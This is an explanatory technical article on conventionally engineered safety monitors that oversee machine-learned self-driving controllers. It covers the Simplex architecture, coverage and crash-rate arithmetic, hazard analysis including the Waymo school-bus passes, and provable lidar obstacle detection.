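# Independent safety monitors for self-driving cars controlled by machine learning

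## Why put an independent monitor over a learned driver

A safety monitor for a self-driving car is a separate system that checks the main driving system while the car is on the road and can override it, usually by braking. The main driving system, the *learned controller*, consists wholly or partly of neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. The monitor, at least in the original version of the idea, contains no machine learning. It is *conventionally engineered*, meaning people write it to a specification and can use established methods to check that it meets that specification. Some authors call it a guard, a checker, a safety layer or a safety supervisor.

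The learned controller can merge, change lanes and get through a busy junction, while a simple monitor may be able to do little more than stop the car. Engineers still let the monitor override the controller because they can establish how the monitor will behave, which they cannot do for the controller by either proof or test driving.

### Verifying a trained network

Engineers who certify flight-control software work from a written specification. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, divide the work into three tasks. Engineers show that the specification meets the system's safety requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that any code the specification doesn't require, such as unused parts of a software library, can do no harm. All three tasks depend on understanding why the program does what it does.

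A trained network gives reviewers very little to examine. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusted until the network gave the right outputs on the training examples. No engineer chose any single weight for a reason that a reviewer could check. Developers hope that a network that works on its training examples will work on all similar cases, but they have no strong method to guarantee it.

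The specification is missing too, as *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), by the same two authors, points out. A specification for a pedestrian detector would have to give a condition on the brightness of several million pixels that holds exactly when a person is in the picture. Developers train a network because nobody can write that condition.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, concluded that it may be intrinsically impossible to verify that vision networks have the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety. They were more hopeful about verifying networks that plan. Researchers can prove some things about small vision networks, such as pointwise robustness, which means that slight changes to one image do not change the network's answer. But that answer can still be wrong, and Bloomfield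 and colleagues found that pointwise robustness provides no evidence that the vehicle as a whole is robust.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) checked a neural controller for a car on a simulated highway against a safety condition for two cars, written in polynomial arithmetic. A successful proof would have guaranteed that the two cars never collide, however long the trip. The controller failed the check, and when the researchers made the car in front brake hard, their sampling produced 3,593 trajectories that ended in a crash. The traffic simulator used in training seldom made leading cars brake hard, so the network had not learned to allow for it. Even this check covered only two cars and relied on an exact formula for safety, which nobody has for a camera image of a crowded crossing.

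### Testing on the road

The alternative is to drive the car and count. Bloomfield and Rushby start from the American record of about 40,000 road deaths a year, a little over 10 per billion miles. Self-driving cars ought to be safer than human drivers, so they suggest a target of at most one death per billion miles. At an average of 30 mph, a billion miles takes 33 million hours, which makes the target $3 \times 10^{-8}$ deaths per hour. (They round this to "around $10^{-7}$", which is about three times more lenient.)

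Their rule for what testing can show is discouraging. If a system runs for $n$ hours without failure, and one has no other information about it, the best prediction is even odds of another $n$ hours without failure. One way to derive the rule is to suppose that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate $\lambda$, and to treat all values of $\lambda$ as equally likely beforehand. After $n$ failure-free hours the probability density of $\lambda$ is $n e^{-n\lambda}$, and the chance of surviving $m$ further hours is

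$$\int_0^\infty n e^{-n\lambda}\, e^{-m\lambda}\, d\lambda = \frac{n}{n+m},$$

which is one half when $m = n$. For 95% odds of surviving $m$ hours, $n$ has to be 19 times $m$.

A fleet that drove a billion miles without killing anyone would have an even chance of driving another billion without a death. A thousand cars driving day and night would need nearly four years to cover a billion miles. A large enough operator could do it, but a single death would end the run, and the extrapolation assumes that the future resembles the past. A retrained network is a new system in this respect, so its mileage count restarts at zero.

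The target may also be too lax. Germany has roughly 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, the former head of Volkswagen, as saying that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. They infer that the public might insist on cars 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which is at least as strict as the $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour that regulators allow airliners. A test of $10^9$ hours would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

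Airliners meet their safety standard, but not by testing alone. Certifiers first examine the design and construction of the software until they are confident that it contains few faults or none. That confidence makes the test results stronger evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby report that, given 95% prior confidence that a system is free of faults, $n$ failure-free hours make another $10n$ likely. The developers of a small braking system might be able to justify such confidence, but the developers of a learned controller cannot, because nobody can examine its design in the required way.

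### The Simplex architecture

In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) explain why adding a second driving system does not solve the problem of an untrustworthy first one. Engineers still have no way to assure either system, and a single cause may make both fail together, which is called a *common-cause failure*. If the two systems differ in design, they will sometimes disagree, with no way to decide which one the car should obey. The paper therefore proposes a second channel that is simpler and more predictable than the main one. It describes safety monitors in general as a variant of an older design, the Simplex architecture.

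Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed Simplex in the 1990s. In Simplex, a capable but unverified controller runs the machine while a simple, verified monitor checks where the controller is taking it. If the check fails, a switch transfers control to an equally simple backup controller.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast program too complicated to verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that they have verified. They run the fast program with a time limit and allow it only to rearrange the list, not to add, drop or alter items. When it finishes, a single pass through the list shows whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if time runs out, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is always correct,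 even if the fast program is faulty, and the user gets the extra speed whenever the fast program works.

Driving is harder to check than sorting because often nobody can say whether a given command was right. In Simplex, the monitor only has to establish that, after the command, the backup will still be able to keep the machine safe. If so, the monitor allows the command, even if it looks odd.

The first uses of Simplex did not involve machine learning. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) addresses factories and defence systems that kept outdated software because a faulty replacement could halt the whole operation. Simplex allowed operators to install a new version while the system was running. The report divides a machine's states into operational states, in which it does its work, mishap states, in which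 it causes damage or injury, and hazardous states, which are neither. The safety margin is the smallest distance between the operational states and the mishap states; for someone near a cliff, it is the distance to the edge. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members put any bugs they liked into the control software. Sha and colleagues reported that control could get better but not worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the method to a process for making semiconductors.

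Sha also counts the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and new, but is supposed to keep the aircraft within limits that a secondary controller could handle. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years.

For this approach to work, Sha requires that errors in the complex, unverified software cannot corrupt the simpler monitor or backup, and that both always run in time. A monitor that shares a processor with the controller fails this requirement if a runaway controller can use up the computing time the monitor needs to brake.

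### Demands, coverage and the crash rate

A few definitions make it possible to calculate what a monitor is worth. A *demand* is a situation in which the controller, left alone, would cause a crash or some other specified harm. The *detection rate* is the share of demands that the monitor recognises in time to act. *Intervention effectiveness* is the share of recognised demands in which the monitor's action prevents the harm. *Coverage* is the share of all demands in which the monitor prevents the harm, which equals the detection rate multiplied by intervention effectiveness. A *false alarm* is an intervention, or an alert that would trigger one, when the controller would not have caused harm.

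The crashes that remain are the demands the monitor fails to cover:

$$\text{crash rate} = \text{demand rate} \times (1 - \text{coverage}).$$

Take a controller that produces $10^{-4}$ demands per hour, one in every 10,000 hours, and a target of $10^{-7}$ crashes per hour. (This borrows the rounded figure for deaths and applies it to all crashes, which is stricter, since most crashes kill nobody.) The monitor may then miss one demand in a thousand, so the required coverage is 99.9%. The same target with other controllers gives:

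| Demands per hour | Miles between demands at 30 mph | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 30,000 | 99.99% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 300,000 | 99.9% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 3 million | 99% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 30 million | 90% |

The formula is attractive because it replaces one claim that nobody can test with two that look testable without tens of millions of hours of driving. A test fleet can observe demands that occur once every 10,000 hours. Testing a coverage of 99.9% takes thousands of demands, but engineers can stage many of these on a track or in simulation.

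Coverage of 99.9% is still demanding, because it is the product of detection and effectiveness, and each must be higher than that, something like 99.95%. If braking prevents the crash in only 99.5% of the demands that the monitor recognises, the crash rate cannot fall below $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, five times the target, even with flawless detection.

Coverage is a share of the demands that a particular controller produces, so the formula holds only for coverage measured on that controller. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, warn that further training of the controller may make its monitor less effective. For a similar reason, engineers cannot calculate coverage from the monitor's overall failure rate. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 occasions would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent,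 but Bloomfield and Rushby call this multiplication simplistic because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. Engineers can avoid assuming independence only if they measure coverage on real demands, or on staged ones that resemble them.

The formula omits crashes that the monitor itself causes. A false alarm that stops the car abruptly can get it hit from behind, so a monitor that raises many false alarms could have high coverage and still make the road more dangerous. The full crash rate needs another term for these crashes.

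### Local and domain models

Sha and colleagues assumed in 1995 that the machine's states are observable. This is reasonable for a pendulum, since a sensor can measure its angle. On a road, much of what matters is other people and their vehicles, and no sensor directly detects that a cyclist is about to turn left. Some part of the system has to infer this from camera pixels, radar echoes or laser returns.

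Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between a *local model* and a *domain model*. The local model is the system's current picture of the road layout, obstacles, other road users and signals around it. The domain model contains the rules for how that picture is expected to change, such as braking physics, tyre friction and human reaction times. A monitor checks an action by running the local model forward under the domain model.

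Suppose the local model places a stationary object 30 metres ahead and gives the car's speed as 13 metres per second (about 30 mph), and the domain model allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared. The car needs $v^2/2a$, or about 14 metres, to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes take effect. The monitor can therefore let the controller continue for a moment. Engineers can write this calculation down, prove properties of it and compare it with real brakes. But if the object is missing from the local model, the monitor would let the car drive into it, however well the calculation had been verified.

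Bloomfield and Rushby therefore classify systems by whether the monitor needs machine learning. In an *assuredly guarded* system, the monitor uses no machine learning to perceive or act, so engineers can assure it by conventional means. Their example is an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system supplies the local model, which here is little more than the drone's position, and an ordinary guidance system takes over if the drone leaves the block. In an *unassuredly guarded* system, the monitor depends on machine learning, usually for perception. A self-driving car belongs in this class if its monitor applies verified rules to positions from a learned perception system. If that system fails to detect a pedestrian, a monitor that uses the same local model as the controller cannot protect the pedestrian. Some research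 monitors rely even more on learning, such as the one in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

The labels "assured" and "unassured" describe what engineers can demonstrate about a monitor, not how many crashes it prevents. A car with an unassured monitor may behave well for years, though no one can guarantee that it will. An assured monitor can fully meet its specification and still have poor coverage if the specification includes only what a simple sensor can measure.

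A monitor simple enough to assure strongly may cover only a few of the hazards on a road. Automatic emergency braking, which US rules will require on new passenger cars by September 2029, is an example. The simplest form uses a radar and control laws derived from the vehicle's dynamics. Bloomfield and Rushby think it feasible to assure such a system strongly within narrow limits, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. It does nothing about hazards outside those limits, and it may brake hard when slowing modestly a little earlier would have been enough. A monitor can keep a drone inside a boundary using only the drone's position, but distance and closing speed account for a much smaller part of what can go wrong on a road. How much of the rest a monitor can cover without machine learning depends first on which hazards its designers choose.

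## Deciding which hazards the monitor will answer for

Engineers who design a conventional safety system start by listing hazards, meaning circumstances with an unacceptably high risk of harm, and write requirements to remove or reduce each one. The designers of a monitor for a learned controller can start from the same list, but they will have to leave some of the hazards to other safeguards. Some road hazards depend on facts that a simple system cannot establish, and braking does not help with others.

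One standard way to list the hazards is HAZOP, a procedure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe. Analysts take each output of a system, such as a car's braking command, choice of lane or list of detected objects, and ask what might happen if it were late, wrong or missing. Törngren and colleagues distinguish four sources of hazardous events: random hardware faults, design faults, performance limitations such as a failure to detect objects in certain conditions, and outside events such as another driver's carelessness. Their safety supervisor deals with the first two when they disable the main channel, and only "potentially" with performance limitations. A monitor over a learned controller has to take performance limitations much more seriously, because a network that never learned to expect hard braking can work exactly as built and still fail to anticipate it, with no fault for hardware diagnostics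 to detect.

### From a hazard to a check

For each hazard, the designers need to ask what information about the world the monitor would need, whether it could get that information without machine learning, and whether a late action would still help. The first two answers limit the detection rate, and the third limits intervention effectiveness.

A stationary obstacle is the easy case because the monitor can use laser returns to detect something solid in the lane without having to identify it, and braking early enough prevents the crash.

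A pedestrian at the kerb is a harder case. Suppose she is 1.5 metres outside the car's path and steps out at 1.5 metres per second, reaching it after one second. When she steps out, the car is 13 metres away and travelling at 13 metres per second. If the monitor reacts at once and the brakes take effect after 0.3 seconds, the car has about 9 metres left to slow down. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it is still moving at nearly 8 metres per second when it reaches her. The impact has about a third of the energy it would have had without braking, which may save her life, but the monitor has not prevented the collision.

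To guarantee that there is no collision, the monitor would have to limit the car's speed before she moves. Let $T$ be the time she needs to reach the car's path, $\tau$ the delay before the brakes take effect and $a$ the braking rate. The worst case is a car that would arrive just as she does, at a distance $vT$. It can stop in time only if

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le vT, \quad\text{that is,}\quad v \le 2a(T-\tau).$$

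With the figures above, the limit is 8.4 metres per second, or about 19 mph. Accounting for the length of the car would lower it further. A monitor with no information about people's intentions would have to impose that limit beside everyone standing near a kerb. Human drivers go faster because they judge who is about to cross, and nobody knows how to write a specification for that judgement.

The same questions, put to ten hazards, give these answers:

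| Hazard | Information the monitor needs | Checkable from geometry and motion alone? | Would a late action help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | Its position; the car's speed and braking distance | Yes | Yes, braking |
| Braking lead car | Gap, both speeds, how hard each car can brake | Yes | Yes, if the gap was adequate |
| Cut-in | The other vehicle's sideways movement; its intention | Partly: the movement, once it begins | Often, but the gap may already be too short |
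| Crossing traffic | Position and speed of vehicles from the side; whether they will give way | Partly: only vehicles in view, and not their intentions | Before the junction, yes; inside it, stopping may make things worse |
| Pedestrian stepping out | Position and movement; intention | Partly: the movement, once it begins | Sometimes; often it only reduces the impact |
| Red light | The signal's colour and the lane it governs | No | Yes, before the stop line |
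| Stopped school bus | That it is a school bus with its signals on; whether the law requires a stop | No | Yes, by stopping and staying stopped |
| Wrong lane | Lane layout, direction of travel, the car's exact position | Partly: oncoming vehicles, but not the meaning of the lane | Braking reduces the impact but leaves the car in the lane |
| Blocking an ambulance | That it is an ambulance, and where it needs to go | No | Braking may cause the harm; the car has to move away |
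| Person under the car after a crash | That an impact occurred, and that someone is underneath | Partly: a strong impact, but not the person | Yes, by not moving again |

The monitor can fully check only two of the ten hazards, and even those checks depend on the domain model. It can measure the gap to the car ahead, but whether the gap is adequate depends on how hard that car can brake, which the designers have to assume.

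Whether the monitor can prevent a collision after a cut-in depends largely on what the other driver does next. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second and another pulls in 10 metres ahead at 20 metres per second. If the other car holds its speed, gentle braking is enough. If it brakes as hard as the following car can, nothing the monitor does after that point will prevent a collision in the lane. The monitor could have prevented it only by leaving more room beforehand in case the other car pulled in.

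Driving in the wrong lane could move up a category if the car had an accurate map and a reliable position estimate, neither of which requires machine learning. But roadworks can reverse a lane overnight and make the map wrong. An accelerometer can register a hard impact, but outward-facing roof sensors can't detect a person under the car. A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian several yards after another car had thrown her under the robotaxi's wheels.

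A monitor can check more than geometry, such as whether the car obeys a red light. *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* describes a monitor that picked out the relevant signal every time within 76 metres and reacted in 40 to 65 milliseconds. Below 25 metres, however, it had trouble telling that signal from irrelevant ones next to it. A car travelling at 13 metres per second needs about 15 metres to stop, including the reaction time, so between 25 and 15 metres from the line the monitor could still stop the car but might be using the wrong light.

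A traffic light that broadcast its colour by radio would remove the need to interpret an image. Törngren and colleagues mention such roadside equipment as one way to reduce the limitations of automated driving. They also note that developers can restrict or modify the car's surroundings only so far before the car stops being useful.

### What the crash record contains

A list of ten hazards doesn't show how often each one occurs. For human drivers, one source for this is *Pre-crash scenario typology for crash avoidance research*, which NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, built from 2004 crash data. It sorts about 5,942,000 police-reported crashes involving cars and other light vehicles into 37 scenarios, each defined by how the vehicles were moving and the critical event just before the crash. The crashes cost an estimated 120 billion dollars and accounted for an estimated 2,767,000 "functional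 years", a measure of life and capacity lost to death and injury.

In *Early Concept Evaluation of a Runtime Monitoring Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, Mehmed, Causevic and colleagues (2022) used NHTSA data on 5.9 million crashes to compare monitoring approaches. They observed that most earlier research had checked only whether the planned path would immediately hit something on the road, and argued that a monitor should also catch unsafe situations that do not lead straight to a collision. They grouped the crashes into five kinds of unsafe vehicle operation and estimated what percentage of the total their preferred approach and several rivals would each detect. They call the evaluation "high-level", so its percentages are better for comparing designs than for predicting coverage. A monitor whose rules apply to a kind of crash may still detect a particular instance too late.

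Deciding which hazards a monitor will cover is useful because it shows what the monitor's rules leave out. In Mehmed's doctoral thesis, *Runtime Monitoring for Safe Automated Driving Systems* (2020), the monitor checks the planned trajectory against two rules: it must not lead into an obstacle on the road, and it must not cross the road's edge. The second rule covers a large class of crashes that a forward obstacle check can miss, since a car drifting towards a ditch may have nothing solid ahead of it. Neither rule covers running a red light at an empty junction.

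Forward braking applies most directly to rear-end crashes, in which a car hits the vehicle ahead. These make up between a quarter and a third of crashes in the United States but less than a tenth of deaths, because people more often die when cars leave the road, collide head-on or hit pedestrians. If self-driving cars had the same mix of crashes as human drivers, a monitor that prevented every rear-end crash and nothing else would have about 30% coverage. A controller with one demand every 10,000 hours requires 99.9%. Braking also prevents some crashes with pedestrians and crossing vehicles, but to reach 99.9% it would have to prevent nearly all crashes of every kind.

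The mix of crashes among human drivers may be the wrong one to use, because learned controllers do not drink or fall asleep, and they make mistakes that few people would make. NHTSA's *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (2026) covers 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which a highly automated system was driving at some point in the last 30 seconds. Analysts assigned each crash a type and recorded details including the vehicles' movements and who had right of way. These records are closer to what a monitor's designers need, but they still count crashes rather than demands, the occasions when a monitor needs to act. If a human driver runs into the back of a robotaxi waiting at a light, the crash is recorded even though the controller did nothing that a monitor should have stopped.

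A disengagement is when automated driving ends during a test, often because the test driver takes over. Records of disengagements include problems that never led to a crash. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) attributed 24% of disengagements with known reasons to prediction, 21% to planning and 17% to perception. Most of the rest concerned the system itself, vehicle control or localisation (working out where the car is). These shares call for caution because testers gave distinct descriptions in only 4% of the reports for 2022 and 2023, and some drivers took over just to be careful.

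### Automatic braking in human-driven cars

Automatic emergency braking is the closest thing to such a monitor already in wide use. It monitors the gap ahead and brakes if the driver does not. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers share data with NHTSA, reported in 2025 that the equipment had cut front-to-rear crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. Pedestrian braking systems reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside a vehicle by only 9%.

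If drivers behave the same with and without the equipment, these reductions measure coverage with a human as the controller. If a class of crashes makes up 30% of the total, a system that prevents half of them prevents 15% of all crashes. On American roads, that would mean several hundred thousand fewer crashes a year. But as the only safeguard over an unverified controller, the same system would lower the crash rate from $10^{-4}$ to $8.5 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour.

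Carmakers could build a more effective system for a driverless car. In human-driven cars, the system limits its braking because drivers dislike it when they are already about to steer round an obstacle, and many of the cars in the field data have older or cheaper sensors. A monitor with good lidar and full authority over the brakes should prevent more than half of rear-end crashes. Better forward-facing sensors would prevent a much smaller share of the other classes of crash.

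Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the American Automobile Association's tests as showing that current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against sideways collisions at intersections. In the association's 2022 tests, the cars avoided a stationary target ahead in 17 of 20 runs at 30 mph, but in only 6 of 20 at 40 mph. In the intersection tests, with a vehicle crossing from the side or the test car turning left across oncoming traffic, they hit the target every time. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a success rate measured against a stationary car ahead will hold for traffic from the side. The tests do not show what braking could achieve at a junction, because manufacturers had built these cars to a voluntary standard weaker than the coming US rule.

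### When only braking and swerving remain

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two opposing views of how much a simple braking monitor can cover. The first is that it misses most of the problem, because forward collisions are only one kind of hazard, as the 37 scenarios show, and human accidents may be a poor guide to how an automated system fails. The second is that the variety of hazards does not matter in the last second, when the car can do little except brake or swerve. On this view, a monitor or a suite of monitors could be acceptable if engineers can assure that it will always choose and carry out the right response.

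The number of scenarios is weaker evidence than it seems, because scenarios describe how a crash came about, and several can end in the same physical situation. The typology lists a lead vehicle that is stopped, slowing down or moving slowly as three separate scenarios, but a single check on gap and closing speed covers them all. The same check works whatever went wrong inside the controller. If the car is about to hit a van, the monitor doesn't need to determine whether the controller failed to detect the van, predicted that it would move or planned a bad path. Prediction and planning together account for 45% of the disengagements with known reasons, and a monitor can catch such errors without reproducing the controller's reasoning. The last-second view is right for the first two of the ten hazards.

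The argument is less convincing when the last second is too short to prevent a collision. The monitor reacted at once to the pedestrian who stepped out 13 metres ahead, but the car still could not avoid hitting them. At a junction, the car may already be in the path of a vehicle coming from the side, and braking will keep it there. Swerving or accelerating might work, but a monitor that swerves must make sure the next lane is empty, the road continues and nobody is standing on the verge. This requires a more detailed local model than braking does, and the monitor was supposed to be simple because its local model was crude.

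A monitor that acts only when a collision is imminent will miss some hazards. It will not act when a car runs a red light with nothing coming, or when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, since the robotaxi may be standing still. The City of San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. The harm from blocking an ambulance falls on a patient streets away, and an emergency stop can easily cause that harm. The monitor will also miss the danger when a person is already under the car, because the collision is over and the further harm comes from driving off.

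The last-second argument therefore holds for collisions that the monitor can recognise while the car still has room to stop. These make up a substantial minority of crashes involving human drivers. Nobody has established the share for learned controllers, and each developer would have to measure it for its own controller.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may cross in front of it, where the bus hides them from view. In September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front and along its other side while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, at least five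 of them after Waymo updated its software to deal with the problem. In one, according to the district, a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December and said nobody had been injured. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, opened its own inquiry into the Austin incidents.

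An obstacle monitor would have had no reason to intervene in Atlanta. The car steered round the school bus, its path was clear as long as no child was in the way, and it was moving slowly enough to stop for anything its sensors could detect. The danger was that the bus might be hiding children. The law deals with that danger by requiring drivers to stop whether or not they can see anyone.

A car that has already stopped beside a school bus only needs to stay there, so a monitor that recognised the situation would have an intervention effectiveness close to 100%. But a monitor restricted to geometry and motion has a detection rate of zero, and therefore zero coverage. To do better, it would have to determine whether the large stationary object is a school bus, whether its signals are on, and whether a barrier between the carriageways exempts oncoming traffic. Developers use machine learning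 for tasks like recognising flashing lights and a stop arm in a camera image, at any angle and in any weather.

Designers could avoid the recognition problem with a broader rule, such as never passing a large stationary vehicle at more than walking pace. But the car would then slow down beside every stopped delivery lorry and city bus, and it would still break the law by passing a school bus with its stop arm out. A radio transmitter on each school bus would work better, since the monitor could detect that the arm was out without interpreting an image. The transmitters would protect children only where school districts had fitted them, and the monitor could not distinguish a broken transmitter from the absence of a bus.

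The designers also have to decide whether an illegal pass that hurts nobody counts as a demand. If they count only collisions, the 19 passes in Austin add nothing to the demand rate, and a monitor that ignored all of them would lose no coverage. If they count the violation as a specified harm, the same monitor would have failed on all 19. The second definition is more useful because a developer can learn from illegal passes before one kills a child. The recall process takes the same approach, because Waymo had to correct the behaviour as a safety defect without waiting for an injury.

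Someone must still be responsible for a hazard that no monitor can check. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, which are checks on lesser claims, such as keeping one metre away from pedestrians. Violations warn that something in the car or its safety argument needs correcting. An operator could count school-bus passes this way from recorded video, with people reviewing the doubtful cases, even if no monitor could have stopped the car at the time. Developers can also change where or when the car drives. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a shuttle on its own isolated track, which does not need sophisticated perception to avoid other traffic. The Austin district requested a milder restriction, asking Waymo to keep its cars off the roads during the hours when school buses were picking up and dropping off children.

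## Seeing the road without machine learning

A monitor that brakes for obstacles needs a model of the car's surroundings that includes them. Without machine learning, camera images are of little help, because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Lidar is easier to work with. It sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, so each reflection gives the distance to a point in a known direction. The monitor can then use geometry to check whether something is sticking up from the road.

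Bloomfield and Rushby mention a local model of this kind, simpler and more cautious than the controller's, as a possible compromise for monitors. Bansal, Kim and colleagues, including Sha, whose Simplex architecture the idea builds on, worked out what such a model can guarantee. Their paper, *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), proves which obstacles an existing detector, Depth Clustering, cannot miss.

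### From laser returns to obstacles

A typical roof-mounted lidar has a spinning vertical stack of lasers, each tilted at a slightly different angle. Bansal and colleagues used recordings from Waymo's cars, whose main lidar has 64 lasers mounted 2.18 metres above the road. The lowest laser points 17.6 degrees below the horizontal, and the highest points 2.4 degrees above it. The lidar takes a new column of 64 readings every 0.136 degrees of rotation, so each full turn produces a grid of distances with 64 rows and about 2,650 columns.

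Depth Clustering, which Igor Bogoslavskyi and Cyrill Stachniss published in 2016, removes the ground from this grid and then groups whatever is left.

To remove the ground, the software works up each column from the lowest laser. It converts each reading into a height and a horizontal distance, and calculates the slope of the line from the previous point to this one:

$$\alpha = \arctan\frac{|\Delta z|}{|\Delta x|}.$$

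The slope is zero on a flat road and 90 degrees on a vertical surface. If the slope changes by more than a threshold, which Bansal and colleagues set at 10 degrees, the software marks the point and everything above it in the column as part of an obstacle.

Suppose a beam pointing 5 degrees downwards hits the road 25 metres away, and there is a van at 26 metres. The next beam up, about 0.3 degrees higher, hits the van 5 centimetres above the road. The slope between the two points is only 3 degrees, so the software classifies the second point as road. The beam above that hits the van at a height of 20 centimetres, directly over the previous point. The slope between these two points is 90 degrees, so the software detects the van.

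The grouping step compares neighbouring returns. If two beams are an angle $\varphi$ apart and measure distances $d_1$ and $d_2$, with $d_1$ the longer, the software calculates the angle between the longer beam and the line joining the two points:

$$\beta = \arctan\frac{d_2 \sin\varphi}{d_1 - d_2\cos\varphi}.$$

A large $\beta$ means the line runs across the beam, as it would on a single surface. A small $\beta$ means the line runs almost along the beam, so the second point probably belongs to something further back. For neighbouring columns of the Waymo lidar, returns at 20 and 20.1 metres give a $\beta$ of about 25 degrees, and returns at 20 and 22 metres give just over 1 degree. With a threshold of 10 degrees, the software groups the first pair together and separates the second. The monitor can then take the nearest point of each group as the distance to an obstacle.

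These calculations take little computing power. Bansal and colleagues cite a run time of 40 milliseconds for 169,600 points on one core of a small embedded processor. An engineer can also explain every decision, because the software classes each point as road or obstacle by a slope that anyone can recalculate.

### What the monitor needs to know about an obstacle

Bansal and colleagues conclude that, to prevent a collision, a detector needs to report only the distance to the obstacle, within a known error, and the stretch of road it blocks. They represent each obstacle as a line segment that the car must not cross. The segment passes through the obstacle's nearest point, at right angles to the direction of the sensor.

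If the detector underestimates the distance to an obstacle, the car stops early, which is a nuisance but does not cause it to hit the obstacle. If the detector overestimates the distance, the car may stop too late. In their tests, they therefore accepted any underestimate but allowed an overestimate of at most 10 centimetres plus 5% of the distance, which is 2.1 metres at a distance of 40 metres. They also required the detection to cover at least 75% of the obstacle's width.

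They drop the obstacle's class, its exact height and its three-dimensional shape. Height matters only if the whole obstacle is above the car's roof. They also drop anything completely hidden behind a detected obstacle, because a car that does not hit a wall will not hit the traffic behind it.

The detector can leave out each object's class, even though recognising objects is most of what a learned perception system does. Let $O_1, \dots, O_M$ be the regions that the obstacles occupy. A path is free of collisions exactly when it never enters their union, $O_1 \cup \dots \cup O_M$, which stays the same however the obstacles are classified. Ignoring class can even be safer. In the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an experimental self-driving car's perception system disregarded a pedestrian because it kept changing its classification of her, which cannot happen in a detector without classes.

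The argument is weaker for moving obstacles, because the regions they occupy change over time and the car needs to know where those regions will be during the next few seconds. A cyclist and a litter bin may take up the same space now, but only the cyclist is likely to have moved two seconds later. Bansal and colleagues accept that knowing an obstacle's class helps with prediction. They prove that a monitor does not need the class once the future regions are known, as they are for stationary obstacles.

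### The smallest obstacle it will always find

Ground removal cannot miss a vertical surface that two beams hit. The slope up to the first point on the surface is some angle $\alpha$, and the slope from there to the second point is 90 degrees. The slope therefore changes by $\alpha$ and then by $90^\circ - \alpha$, and one of these changes must be at least 45 degrees, far above the threshold of 10. If only one beam hits the surface, the software detects it only when $\alpha$ exceeds 10 degrees.

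The guarantee therefore depends on how tall an obstacle must be for two beams to hit it. Neighbouring beams separated by an angle $\delta$ (in radians) hit a distant upright surface about $\delta x$ apart, where $x$ is the distance to the surface. Two beams always hit an obstacle of height $2\delta x$. Somewhat shorter obstacles are also covered, because a single low beam is often enough to detect them.

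The exact minimum height follows a sawtooth as the distance grows, because different beams come into play. Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line above all the teeth, which gives a rule that people can use:

$$y \ge kx + b.$$

If an obstacle's height $y$ and distance $x$ satisfy this condition, the detector finds it. The slope $k$ comes mainly from the spacing of the beams, and $b$ is the offset that keeps the line above every tooth. Both also depend on the lidar's height and the threshold angle, so engineers have to recalculate them if they change or move the sensor. Obstacles that do not touch the ground, such as the body of a car 27 centimetres above the road, need a separate line. For the Waymo lidar, the exact minimum height was below half a metre at every distance up to the sensor's range of 75 metres.

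The guarantee comes with several conditions:

- Each beam must return from the first solid thing it hits.
- The obstacle must be wide enough that it cannot fit between two columns of readings. For the Waymo lidar this means about 18 centimetres at 75 metres.
- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. The lowest beam reaches the road 6.7 metres away, so the car needs other sensors for anything nearer.
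- The face of the obstacle must be steeper than the 10-degree threshold. The software would treat a long, shallow ramp as road.

The proof also covers only ground removal, not the later steps that group the points and filter out noise. A filter that deletes small groups to avoid false alarms could delete a real obstacle that ground removal had found, so anyone who relies on the guarantee has to extend it to the filter or leave the filter out.

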